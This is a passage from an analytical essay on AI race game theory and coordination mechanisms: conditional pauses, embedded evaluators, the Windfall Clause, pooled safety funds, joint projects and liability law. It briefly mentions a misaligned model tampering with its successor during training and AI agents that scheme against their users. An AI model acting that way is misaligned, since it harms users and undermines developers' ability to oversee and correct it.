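A permanent punishment also makes false alarms more harmful. Suppose that *p* is 0.9 and each round has a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm that sets off the race. The value of staying careful falls from 105 to 96. This is still better than cheating, but there is a 47 per cent chance that a false alarm starts a race before AGI arrives, even though neither country cheated. The countries would lose less if they raced for only a few rounds and then tried cooperating again, but a shorter punishment would also deter cheating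 less.

### When reciprocity is enough

*Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) replaces the two calculating countries with a population of developers who tend to copy whichever strategy is doing best. Developers meet in races towards a prize. A careful developer completes one step per round and pays for its precautions, while a careless one completes *s* steps (*s* > 1) and pays nothing, but has a probability *r* of a disaster that wipes out its gains. Some developers are always careful, some are always careless, and conditional ones start carefully and then copy what their rival did in the previous round.

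When the finish is near, the prize matters far more than anything earned on the way. Two careful developers share it. A careless developer beats a careful one to the whole prize, and gets it *s* times as fast, unless it suffers a disaster. With the prize set at 1, the payoffs per unit of time are roughly:

| | Against a careful rival | Against a careless rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful developer** | 1/2 | 0 |
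| **Careless developer** | *s*(1 − *r*) | *s*(1 − *r*)/2 |

If careless developers are *s* times as fast as careful ones, two careful developers do better than two careless ones when the risk *r* is above 1 − 1/*s*. But developers who copy whatever succeeds become careful only if care does better against an equal mix of careful and careless rivals, which requires *r* to be above 1 − 1/(3*s*). If careless developers are one and a half times as fast, developers become careless at risks between 33 and 78 per cent, even though all would be better off careful. In a simulation with a prize 100 steps away, 81 per cent of developers were always careless at a risk of 75 per cent, and almost none were at 90 per cent.

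Conditional developers do no better than the others in a short race, because they fall behind in the first round and never catch up. In a long race, losing one round matters little, and the earnings along the way matter more than the prize. When the prize was a million steps away, always-careless developers made up no more than about a fifth of the population, even with a risk of 75 per cent. Reciprocity was most useful when monitors caught little of the unsafe work, but unconditional care worked better when they caught most of it.

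In this model, as in RAND's, reciprocity therefore works best when the end is far away, although the two rest on very different assumptions about how developers decide. Han and colleagues also warn that announcing that AGI is imminent could make developers less careful. In a short race, adding developers makes matters worse because a single careless one can beat the rest.

### Penalties, rewards and who pays for them

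In the range of risk where developers become careless against their common interest, outsiders can help by slowing careless developers down or speeding careful ones up. Suppose the risk is 75 per cent and a sanction cuts careless developers' speed from 1.5 steps to 1.2. The risk above which developers choose to be careful then falls from 78 to 72 per cent, so they become careful. A reward, such as extra computing power, that let careful developers complete 1.25 steps would have the same effect, because only the ratio of the two speeds matters. Unlike the sanction, the reward would also bring the benefits of AI sooner.

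Sanctions do harm when the risk is low. At a risk of 20 per cent, two careless developers do 20 per cent better than two careful ones, even after allowing for disasters, but with the same sanction they would do 4 per cent worse. The same team found in a later paper, *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments Through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2021), that punishment can suppress useful innovation in this way, and that rewards for safe developers avoid the problem in several cases.

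These results probably exaggerate the danger of too much regulation, because a disaster in the 2019 model harms only the developer that caused it. If the disaster also harmed rivals and the public, society would benefit from carelessness only at much lower levels of risk.

The models also do not specify who would impose the penalties. Suppose that one of five developers would gain 6 by racing, and that each of the other four can impose a penalty of 2.5 on it at a cost of 1 to itself. Deterring it would take at least three penalties. A developer that left the punishing to the other three would be just as safe and save its money. Punishment is therefore a public good too, and economists call the temptation to leave it to others the second-order free-rider problem. The threat is also hard to believe, because once a developer has raced, punishing it costs something and cannot undo the damage.

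RAND's grim trigger avoids this problem because a country that answers racing with racing gets 50 instead of 34, so retaliating is in its own interest. But retaliation also brings back the danger that the agreement was meant to prevent. If there are several developers, it hurts those that kept the agreement as much as the one that broke it. A fine on the cheat alone would be much less destructive, but the developers would have to share the burden of imposing it or get somebody else to do so.

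### Pauses triggered by failed tests

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have designed a conditional agreement specifically for frontier developers. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, calls it the most developed proposal for a pause. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
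3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and find ways to reduce the risk.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

The third step gives a developer much less reason to hide a failure or rush the repair. Suppose a developer leads by three months and needs two months to fix a model that failed. Its lead shrinks to one month if it pauses alone, but stays at three if its rivals pause for the same two months. An agreed test is also the kind of intermediate target that helped groups in the laboratory experiments.

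However, the pause is most expensive for rivals whose own models have not failed, and they may argue that those models are not similar enough to count. A developer in the lead would want tests that are hard to fail. One far behind might welcome a failure, since a pause would cost it little. Much therefore depends on who runs the tests and who decides what follows. Alaga and Schuett describe several versions:

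| Version | Who decides that a developer must pause | What holds the developer to it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The developer itself | Public pressure |
| Pausing agreement | The developers, in a joint agreement | The terms they agreed with each other |
| Mutual auditor | An auditor that every developer has hired | Its own contract with the auditor |

A mutual auditor could compare developers without showing any of them a rival's secrets. A developer would also find it harder to influence the auditor than a test it ran itself. But Felstead warns that the features that make a pause reliable also make it more likely to break antitrust law.

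Even experts who have seen the same evidence can disagree about whether a developer has crossed a threshold. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR examined Anthropic's assessment of how far AI could automate AI research. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. If that threshold had triggered an industry-wide pause, every developer would have had a stake in whether it had been crossed.

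The timing of the tests also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators have usually seen a model only shortly before release. By then a misaligned model could already have done harm inside the company, for example by tampering with its successor. The problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it. A scheme based on failed tests would therefore need evaluators who can examine models during training.

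### What developers said in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which described how AI was speeding up the company's research and might one day design its own successors. Anthropic wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if there were systems for checking that others had stopped, and if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

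This has the form of "I will if you will", but it is a prediction about Anthropic's behaviour, not a promise. Anthropic wrote that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who settles disputes, but it proposed no answers. The incentives it described are close to a prisoner's dilemma, because a developer that secretly continued while others paused could take the lead. It also thought training runs would be far easier to hide than missile silos, partly because the same computers have many other uses. Countries have verified arms agreements before, but Anthropic noted that they took decades to build the necessary systems and trust.

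The staff petition *Pacing the Frontier* followed on 28 July. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces its text and an early count of 1,224 signatures. The petition's signatories wrote that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to help develop the tools for pacing, but not to slow anyone down yet. This limited request helped win support from people who disagreed about whether a slowdown was already necessary.

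Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. By one early count, about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3 per cent at OpenAI and 2 per cent at Google, including DeepMind. Mowshowitz noted that Elon Musk's xAI was conspicuously missing. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the petition, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI helped shape its wording.

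Altman told reporters that pacing AI as it became more capable was "in everyone's interest". Cooperation is also in everyone's interest in a prisoner's dilemma, yet each side does better by defecting. The petition's request for tools is more useful than this general agreement, because without verification a developer cannot make its restraint depend on what its rivals do. Verification is a public good that no single developer has enough reason to pay for, so it made sense to ask a government to provide it.

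Amodei published his plan for pacing on 12 September, and Berkowitz reports that the heads of three rival developers endorsed it within nine hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after publication, although he had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown. Early that afternoon, Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier. That evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details still needed work.

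None of these endorsements set a limit on development or a date for slowing down, but they may still have been useful. In a coordination game, a developer needs to believe that others would rather be careful, and public statements by all four leading American companies are some evidence of that. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same statements provide little reassurance, since a developer that planned to race would also want its rivals to slow down. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the companies see their situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI will slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. Investors add to the pressure, and AI companies' shares fell after the announcements.

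Embedding evaluators was the only part of the plan on which a rival promised specific action. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. He also said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Anthropic had acted first, without conditions, and OpenAI followed. This looks like reciprocity, but a company gives up much less by granting evaluators access than by surrendering a lead.

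### Evaluators inside the companies

METR had already shown that one organisation could examine several rivals. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR's role resembled that of Alaga and Schuett's mutual auditor, except that METR could not order a company to pause. It also needed the companies' approval to release any non-public information.

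The evaluators who arrived at Anthropic in October can see more. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's and could examine information too sensitive to publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, as Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require them to remove some sensitive information.

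In practice these removals can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, which an agreement on pacing would need to measure. The evaluators could publish their main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had removed material. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, because it could have helped other developers move faster.

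Anthropic's reason is fair, because the best evidence of how fast a developer is progressing often also reveals its methods. Rivals must therefore rely on the evaluators' judgement, but METR's staff were very uncertain how to interpret much of what they saw. Fuller disclosure would not have settled the question, because Anthropic's researchers were uncertain too.

Critics doubt that METR is independent enough to deserve this trust. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has.

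METR does lack the authority of a bank supervisor, to which Amodei compared embedded evaluators. It cannot stop a training run and does not have the power of the state behind it. But an evaluator can be useful to rivals without any power to punish. In RAND's game, a country only needs to learn that the other is racing, because it can then respond by itself. Rivals would learn something even from METR's expulsion, if they heard about it. The concern about social ties is harder to dismiss, because an evaluator cannot reassure rivals who suspect it of favouring Anthropic.

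Other evaluators could reduce this dependence on METR. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture. It says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. A large commercial partner may find this standard harder to meet than a nonprofit would. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up embedded evaluation. It also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way of paying for them. Evaluators may hesitate to criticise a developer that pays them directly, but if developers pay jointly, each will be tempted to leave the cost to the others.

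In OpenAI's pilot, each of the four outside organisations works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could matter a great deal in an agreement on pacing, because a warning that arrives too late cannot deter cheating.

### What binds anyone and what stays hidden

None of the steps taken in 2026 requires a developer to slow down if its rivals do. The steps differ mainly in what would happen if a company broke its commitment and how likely outsiders would be to find out.

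| Step | What a company has promised | What would happen if it broke its word | What outsiders still could not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June statement | Nothing firm | Criticism | Whether rivals had met the condition |
| July petition | Nothing | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| September endorsements | No specific slowdown | Criticism | Whether a company had slowed down |
| METR's access to Anthropic | Employee-like access and no veto | METR could publicise it | Evidence that Anthropic removes |
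| OpenAI's pilot | Access within an agreed scope | The assessors could publicise it | Work outside that scope |

Evaluators can more easily confirm that a company is following a procedure than that it is hiding nothing. They can check whether it tested a model before continuing to train it. But to rule out a secret training run, they would need to know about all the computers the company uses, including rented ones. They would also struggle to detect a slowdown that was only partly real, in which a company delayed one large training run while its researchers kept finding ways to make the next one more efficient.

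The largest gap in verification is at developers that have no embedded evaluators. Berkowitz reported in September that nobody in China was changing their mind in a similar way, and no Chinese developer has joined these arrangements. Rivals could not be certain that a developer without embedded evaluators had sped up until it released a stronger model, perhaps months later. With the numbers used in the repeated game, an agreement could survive seven months of undetected racing if AGI had a 10 per cent chance of arriving each month, but only three months if the chance were 20 per cent.

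## Sharing the gains and building together

Evaluators can miss a secret training run, so an agreement is safer if its members have little to gain from starting one. Much of that gain comes from the gap between what the winner and loser of a race receive. If the winner has to share the gains, being first is worth less, so a developer gives up less by being careful.

In RAND's two-country game, the winner gets 100 and the loser 20, so racing against a careful rival is worth 0.2 × 80 = 16, more than the shared cost of 10. If the countries agree in advance that the winner will give the loser 20, the winner keeps 80 and the loser gets 40. Racing is then worth only 0.2 × 40 = 8, and mutual care becomes an equilibrium, though mutual racing remains one too. With even odds of winning, each country's expected payoff is 60 with or without the transfer. Only an equal split would remove the incentive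 to race altogether.

### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies promise in advance to donate part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could produce them. Their main aims were to help people who lose their jobs to AI and to limit inequality, though they also hoped to reduce international competition over the benefits. The promise works like an income tax with brackets that grow with the world economy:

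| Company's profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this bracket that it donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

World output is now more than $100 trillion a year, so a company would owe nothing on roughly its first $100 billion of annual profit. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It pays nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 per cent of the next $2,412 billion and 20 per cent of the remaining $2,320 billion:

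0.01 × 2,412 + 0.2 × 2,320 = $488 billion

This is just under a tenth of its profit.

The clause would be a binding contract. American law generally lets managers donate a company's money if they can expect the company to benefit, and courts judge the decision by what the managers knew at the time. For a company with a 1 per cent chance of such profits, O'Keefe and colleagues put the present cost of signing at $649 million, about 60 per cent more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. Discounting at their stated rate of 10 per cent gives a figure closer to $1 billion. They compare the clause to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was worth about $100 million. The options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion, but they were reasonable pay when Facebook granted them.

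This defence works best for a company that is unlikely to ever owe anything. Shareholders in a leading developer today might object that the board is giving away profits they already expected.

### How a pledge makes a race safer

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), Bova, Müller and Harack of the research group Modeling Cooperation tested whether the clause would also reduce danger. They added it to the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, in which each team gives up speed for safety, and concentrated on the version where every team's capability is public.

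Suppose the leader's capability exceeds the runner-up's by Δ, and the leader chooses a safety level of *s*. To win, the runner-up has to go below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth slightly less than *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is enmity. The runner-up therefore stays behind as long as

*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without being overtaken, so it chooses a safety level of *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead and *e* is the level of enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

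Now suppose that the winner must donate a share τ of its prize. Let *d* be how much worse a developer finds a donation than keeping the money itself, on a scale where 1 is as bad as a disaster. If the AI is safe, the winner's payoff is 1 − τ*d* instead of 1. The loser values the part that the winner keeps at 1 − *e* and the part that it donates at 1 − *d*. The gap between winning and losing shrinks from *e* to (1 − τ)*e*, and dividing this by the winner's payoff gives the new level of enmity:

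*e*′ = (1 − τ)*e* / (1 − τ*d*)

If *d* is 0.25, a pledge of two thirds lowers enmity from 0.5 to 0.2. The leader in the example can now be completely safe. It keeps only a third of its prize, but its expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.83 because it no longer risks a disaster.

Developers may have to sign an agreement before they know who will lead. The table shows averages over all possible capabilities for two developers, with enmity of 0.5 and μ = 2.

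| Share pledged | Chance of disaster if *d* = 0.25 | Developer's average payoff | Chance of disaster if *d* = 0.6 | Developer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23% | 0.58 | 23% | 0.58 |
| 10% | 21% | 0.59 | 22% | 0.56 |
| 50% | 14% | 0.65 | 17% | 0.48 |
| 90% | 3% | 0.73 | 5% | 0.41 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.75 | 0% | 0.40 |

A developer benefits from signing if doing so brings it more than 0.58. A pledge of the whole prize is worth 1 − *d*, so developers would accept one if *d* is below 0.42, that is, if they like the causes enough. Like the assurance contracts described earlier, the clause takes effect only if every developer signs, so no developer has to compete under a burden its rivals don't share.

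Developers have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous. If there are four developers instead of two, they would accept a full pledge as long as *d* is below 0.62. They would sign even if they disliked the donations more than they disliked a rival's victory, because the race without a clause is so likely to end in disaster.

These results depend on very large pledges. The company in the 2060 example would donate about 10 per cent of its profit, which in this model lowers the chance of disaster only from 23 to 21 per cent. Under the same schedule, even a company whose profit equalled a tenth of world output would donate only 18 per cent of that profit. The original clause would therefore do little to slow a race, though it might greatly help people who lose their jobs.

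### Whether the winner would pay

A company gives up very little by promising money it may never earn, but keeping the promise could cost it hundreds of billions of dollars. Bova and colleagues conclude that developers would rarely want to leave the clause after learning who was ahead. But under their formulas, a leader whose advantage Δ is at least as large as *e* would be completely safe without any clause, so the clause only costs it money. This happens in 56 per cent of races in the two-developer example, so the leader, which is the developer most likely to owe the money, often has the least reason to pay it.

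A company could also avoid paying through loopholes or creative accounting. O'Keefe and colleagues think careful drafting and monitoring would prevent some of this, but concede that the clause alone could not stop a company from deliberately breaking its contract. Bova and colleagues add that the winner might be powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings against it.

Developers that refuse to sign could offer investors a larger share of any windfall and might outcompete those that do sign. The schedule limits this disadvantage, since signatories owe nothing until their profits are enormous and always keep at least half of each additional dollar. Bova and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring every developer to sign, but then a single refusal would cancel the whole arrangement. The rule might work for a few American companies but would be hard to extend to Chinese ones.

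Some critics would rather have governments tax windfall profits. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that this might be better, but reply that a windfall clause needs only the companies' consent, not a political majority, and can send money abroad more easily than a national tax. The model assumes that the prize is divisible. This is true of profits, but neither a tax nor a donation can share out a decisive military advantage, which also makes winning attractive.

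### Giving away shares

A company can avoid some of these doubts by giving away shares now instead of promising profits later. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic announced in October that it would commit 5 per cent of its shares to a new fund if its stockholders approved. The board may add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by 50 per cent above a set baseline. The fund could make large donations to nonprofits or directly pay particular groups, such as workers whose jobs AI has disrupted. According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026), about 20 per cent of the company's shares will go to the public good, counting donations pledged by its founders and employees.

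Like the Windfall Clause, the fund gives away more as the company succeeds, but it doesn't require a windfall first. It is also easier to change, because the additional shares are at the board's discretion and Anthropic owns the fund outright. OpenAI has a similar arrangement on a larger scale. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* reports that OpenAI valued its foundation's endowment at about $130 billion, when the whole company was worth just over $500 billion.

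Neither arrangement is likely to make a race much safer. In the model above, a pledge of 20 per cent lowers the chance of disaster from 23 to 20 per cent, and only if every developer makes it. Rivals would have a more direct reason to accept losing if they owned shares in each other, but competition authorities might object.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

A developer could go further and help whoever is ahead. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but the Charter describes a typical trigger as "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

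Such a promise would leave the leader with one fewer rival, and with more staff and computing power for safety work. In *Racing to the Precipice*, three bitter enemies who don't know anyone's capability, including their own, have a 67 per cent chance of causing a disaster when μ is 1. If one of them drops out, the chance falls to 50 per cent, even without counting any help it gives the others.

However, OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is safety-conscious and how likely it is to succeed. In a close race, it could reasonably believe that its own chances were just as good. The promise also depends on trust in the leader's values, and rivals in a race usually lack that trust.

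OpenAI appears never to have invoked the promise. The closest it came to joining a rival was in November 2023, when its board dismissed Sam Altman and asked Amodei to replace him and consider merging the two companies. Amodei refused both, as 新智元's *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局！最强AI只剩一家，否则熔掉全世界GPU* (2026) recounts. The board approached him during a leadership crisis, not because Anthropic was about to build AGI.

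It is unclear whether the promise still holds, and a rival would be unwise to rely on it now. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but Euronews (2026) reported in April that the company's new statement of principles did not mention stepping aside. According to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026), Altman told staff in October that OpenAI must not lose ground to competitors.

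### Pooled funds for safety research

Sharing the gains makes racing less attractive but does not pay for the safety work that developers leave to each other. For that, companies and governments can pool their resources, either in a fund or in a joint project:

| Design | Who pays | What outsiders do not get | How free-riding can return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled research fund | Companies, governments and charities, as much as they like | A say in which projects receive grants | Companies use the results without donating |
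| "CERN for AI" devoted to safety | Member states, by an agreed formula | Computing time, research posts and votes | Members underpay or leave |
| Single project with exclusive rights | Members, with money, staff and computers | The most advanced models | Members secretly run rival projects |

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, set up an AI safety fund in October 2023. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* puts its size at just over $10 million. The money came from the four companies, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. In December 2025, Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, who will share more than $5 million. One of them, Apollo Research, is building monitors to detect AI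 agents that scheme against their users. The Forum will spend the remaining money on narrow projects on urgent problems.

The British government's AI Security Institute runs a larger fund, the Alignment Project, which started with £15 million in July 2025. By February 2026 it had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The fund received more than 800 applications and gave grants to 60 projects. Its other funders include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Canadian and Australian government institutes and several charities, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*.

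Both funds pay for research that any developer can use, including those that gave nothing. Google, Meta and xAI are not among the Alignment Project's listed funders, but this doesn't prove they are free-riding, since they may pay for similar research themselves. Donations may also crowd out a company's own safety spending.

Voluntary funds can also be short-lived. In February the Institute said applications for a second round would open in the summer, and the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* also announced a second round. The Institute now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

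The two funds total roughly $46 million. If Anthropic is worth $1 trillion, the 5 per cent of its shares promised to its public benefit fund are worth about a thousand times as much. So far, companies have been much more willing to promise a share of their future wealth than to pool money for safety research now.

### A CERN for AI safety

CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics, was founded in 1954 and built a particle collider that no member would have paid for alone. Its member states contribute in proportion to their national income. A similar laboratory for AI safety could buy computing power that universities cannot afford and publish its results for every developer to use.

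An agreed formula prevents some free-riding, because everyone can see who has not paid. But states can still refuse to join. In the earlier illustration, five developers with $100 billion each at stake do best by spending $6.2 billion between them. If they share this equally, each pays $1.24 billion and expects to lose $0.2 billion from the remaining risk. If one leaves, the other four do best by spending $6 billion. The one that left pays nothing and expects to lose only $0.25 billion, so it saves about $1.2 billion.

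A joint laboratory therefore has to offer each member something worth at least $1.2 billion that outsiders cannot have. It could offer computing time, jobs for the member's researchers and contracts for its companies. It should share its safety methods with outsiders, because withholding them from a careless outsider would endanger the members too.

Such a laboratory would also leave its members free to race.

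### One project with exclusive rights

The most ambitious design would end the race by having the largest AI companies merge, or do their research through one organisation that supplied new models to participating countries. Altman described it to OpenAI's staff in October 2026, in a meeting first reported by The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. He called it the "Demis plan" because Demis Hassabis had proposed a CERN for AI about ten years earlier.

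新智元 points out that Altman's version goes much further than CERN, whose members built one machine together but did not merge competing businesses. It also goes further than the industry body Hassabis has recently promoted, which would regulate its own members. OpenAI's leaders raised a similar idea in 2023, suggesting that major governments could set up a project to absorb many existing ones.

Members would contribute partly by giving up their best researchers, computers and unreleased models. In return they would get access to the project's models, which outsiders would receive only if the members agreed. Members would find it harder to get away with contributing too little than in a safety laboratory, because the project could withhold its models from a member that did not contribute.

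The greater danger is that a member keeps some of its researchers and computers for a secret project. Suppose that in RAND's game the two countries build AGI together and get 60 each. One of them considers racing in secret. If it wins, it gets 100, and its racing costs both countries 10 in added danger. If it loses, what it gets depends on whether the joint project has found out:

| If the secret project loses | The cheat gets | Cheating pays if its chance of winning is above |
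|---|---|---|
| The joint project does not find out and shares equally | 60 − 10 = 50 | 25% |
| The joint project finds out and gives it only the loser's 20 | 20 − 10 = 10 | 62.5% |

Generous, unconditional sharing can therefore encourage cheating, because the cheat can try to win everything and still collect its share if it fails. A joint project needs to make sharing depend on compliance, which again requires verification. One advantage over an agreement between separate developers is that, if the project really controls most of the best researchers and computers, a secret rival is unlikely to have a 62.5 per cent chance of beating it.

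The threat of losing a share of the gains would not deter a country that never joined the project from developing AI on its own. Its chances of success would depend on how many computers and researchers remained outside the project, and keeping it from using them would require something like a treaty.

### Who would control a single project

A single project would decide when to release a model, which countries could have it and when to stop development. 新智元 observes that this would leave only one organisation in the world able to build the most powerful AI, as would another of Altman's three scenarios, in which a company with self-improving AI uses its new wealth to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. The companies agree to this in a merger, but their initial consent does not protect them, or anyone else, from later abuse.

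Altman called the scenario with one dominant company "terrible". Euronews reported that in April he had compared AGI to a "ring of power" and argued that nobody should have it. A project owned by many countries would spread formal control more widely, but *The Manhattan Trap*'s warning about coups would still apply, because the people who ran the system could turn it against the governments that paid for it.

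Members could reduce this danger by keeping the computers in several countries, so that none could run the system alone. They could also adopt a voting rule like Weitzman's, requiring three quarters of the votes to release a more powerful model but only one quarter to withdraw it. Such rules would protect cautious members only if the countries that physically controlled the computers obeyed them.

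A merger would also remove some of the pressures that now make developers more careful. Researchers could no longer leave for a safer competitor, and such moves are the main force behind Amodei's race to the top. Evaluators could no longer compare developers' precautions. If the project chose a flawed method of control, there might be no independent team at the frontier to notice. But the project could take as long as it needed to find the flaw itself, which no company in a close race can do.

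A merger of the leading companies is unlikely for now. In October OpenAI was hurrying to raise about $30 billion before Anthropic went public, and the two were arguing over how to count revenue. Even modest cooperation has aroused suspicion. Yildirim (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* that the three companies had been working together on safety for several weeks, and that many people doubted their motives because they wanted relief from antitrust law.

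Altman seemed to prefer an international inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would leave companies separate but hold them to common rules. The companies' plans are more limited. 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hoped to launch a standards body by early 2027, but had not agreed on whether it should test models itself or leave testing to others.

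## Laws and treaties that make every developer contribute

A developer can refuse to join any of the arrangements described so far. The classic remedy for free-riding is government compulsion, such as taxing everyone to pay for a public good like national defence or forbidding everyone to do something harmful. A government can compel companies within its borders but not other states, which have to agree to a treaty.

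### Fines and mandatory tests

Suppose two companies in one country face the payoffs of RAND's game with a shared cost of 10. Racing gains a company 6 if its rival is careful and 16 if its rival races. The government now fines any company that races:

| Expected fine for racing | What the companies do |
|---|---|
| Below 6 | Both race |
| 6 to 16 | Both are careful or both race, depending on what each expects |
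| Above 16 | Both are careful |

The expected fine is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught, so if inspectors catch half of the companies that race, the fine must be above 32 to guarantee that both companies will be careful.

Existing fines are far too small to have this effect. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Its maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about a millionth of what Anthropic is worth. The law is more useful for the information it gives outsiders. A regulator with the power to block a release would deter racing much better, because a developer that cheated could not collect the prize.

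A mandatory test also removes much of the competitive disadvantage of testing. A company that spends two extra months on tests its rivals skip loses two months of its lead, but it loses no ground to them if the law requires everyone to run the same tests. Taxpayers fund the inspectors, so punishing cheats no longer depends on companies that each leave it to the others.

However, officials have to know which tests to require, and that is hard while the threshold for safety is uncertain. A detailed rule may soon be out of date.

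### Making developers pay for the harm

Liability law lets the developer, which usually knows most about its own system, choose its precautions, and makes it pay if those precautions fail. Suppose a developer's AI could cause a disaster that costs the developer $100 billion and everyone else $4,900 billion. As in the earlier illustration, spending *x* billion dollars on safety leaves a disaster risk of *e*^(−*x*), and the developer stops spending when another dollar would cut its own expected losses by less than a dollar.

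| What the developer has to pay for | Loss it takes into account | Safety spending | Risk left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own losses | $100bn | $4.6bn | 1% |
| All harm, until it is bankrupt at $1,000bn | $1,000bn | $6.9bn | 0.1% |
| All harm | $5,000bn | $8.5bn | 0.02% |

Liability cuts the risk to a tenth even though the company could pay for only a fifth of the damage. But the risk is still five times as high as it should be, and a smaller company would take even less care.

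The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed closing this gap with punitive damages for near misses. The bankrupt company in the table ignores $4,000 billion of the harm. If near misses are 100 times as common as disasters and safety spending reduces both in the same proportion, a penalty of $40 billion for each near miss would make up for this and raise the company's spending to $8.5 billion. However, a court would have to estimate how close an accident came to being a disaster.

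Shared liability is another option. Under the American Price-Anderson Act, every operator of a large nuclear power plant must contribute if an accident at any of the plants costs more than that plant's own insurance covers. This gives the operators a reason to watch each other. A similar rule for AI developers would make a rival's carelessness a direct financial risk to each of them, though no pool of companies could cover the worst disasters.

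### Taxes and subsidies on computing power

A government can also change the price of computing power, the input that developers use for both capabilities and safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model a race in which each developer buys computing power and divides it between the two. If it uses *Xₚ* for performance and *Xₛ* for safety, it achieves

performance *p* = *BXₚ*^β

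safety *s* = *AXₛ*^α / *p*^θ

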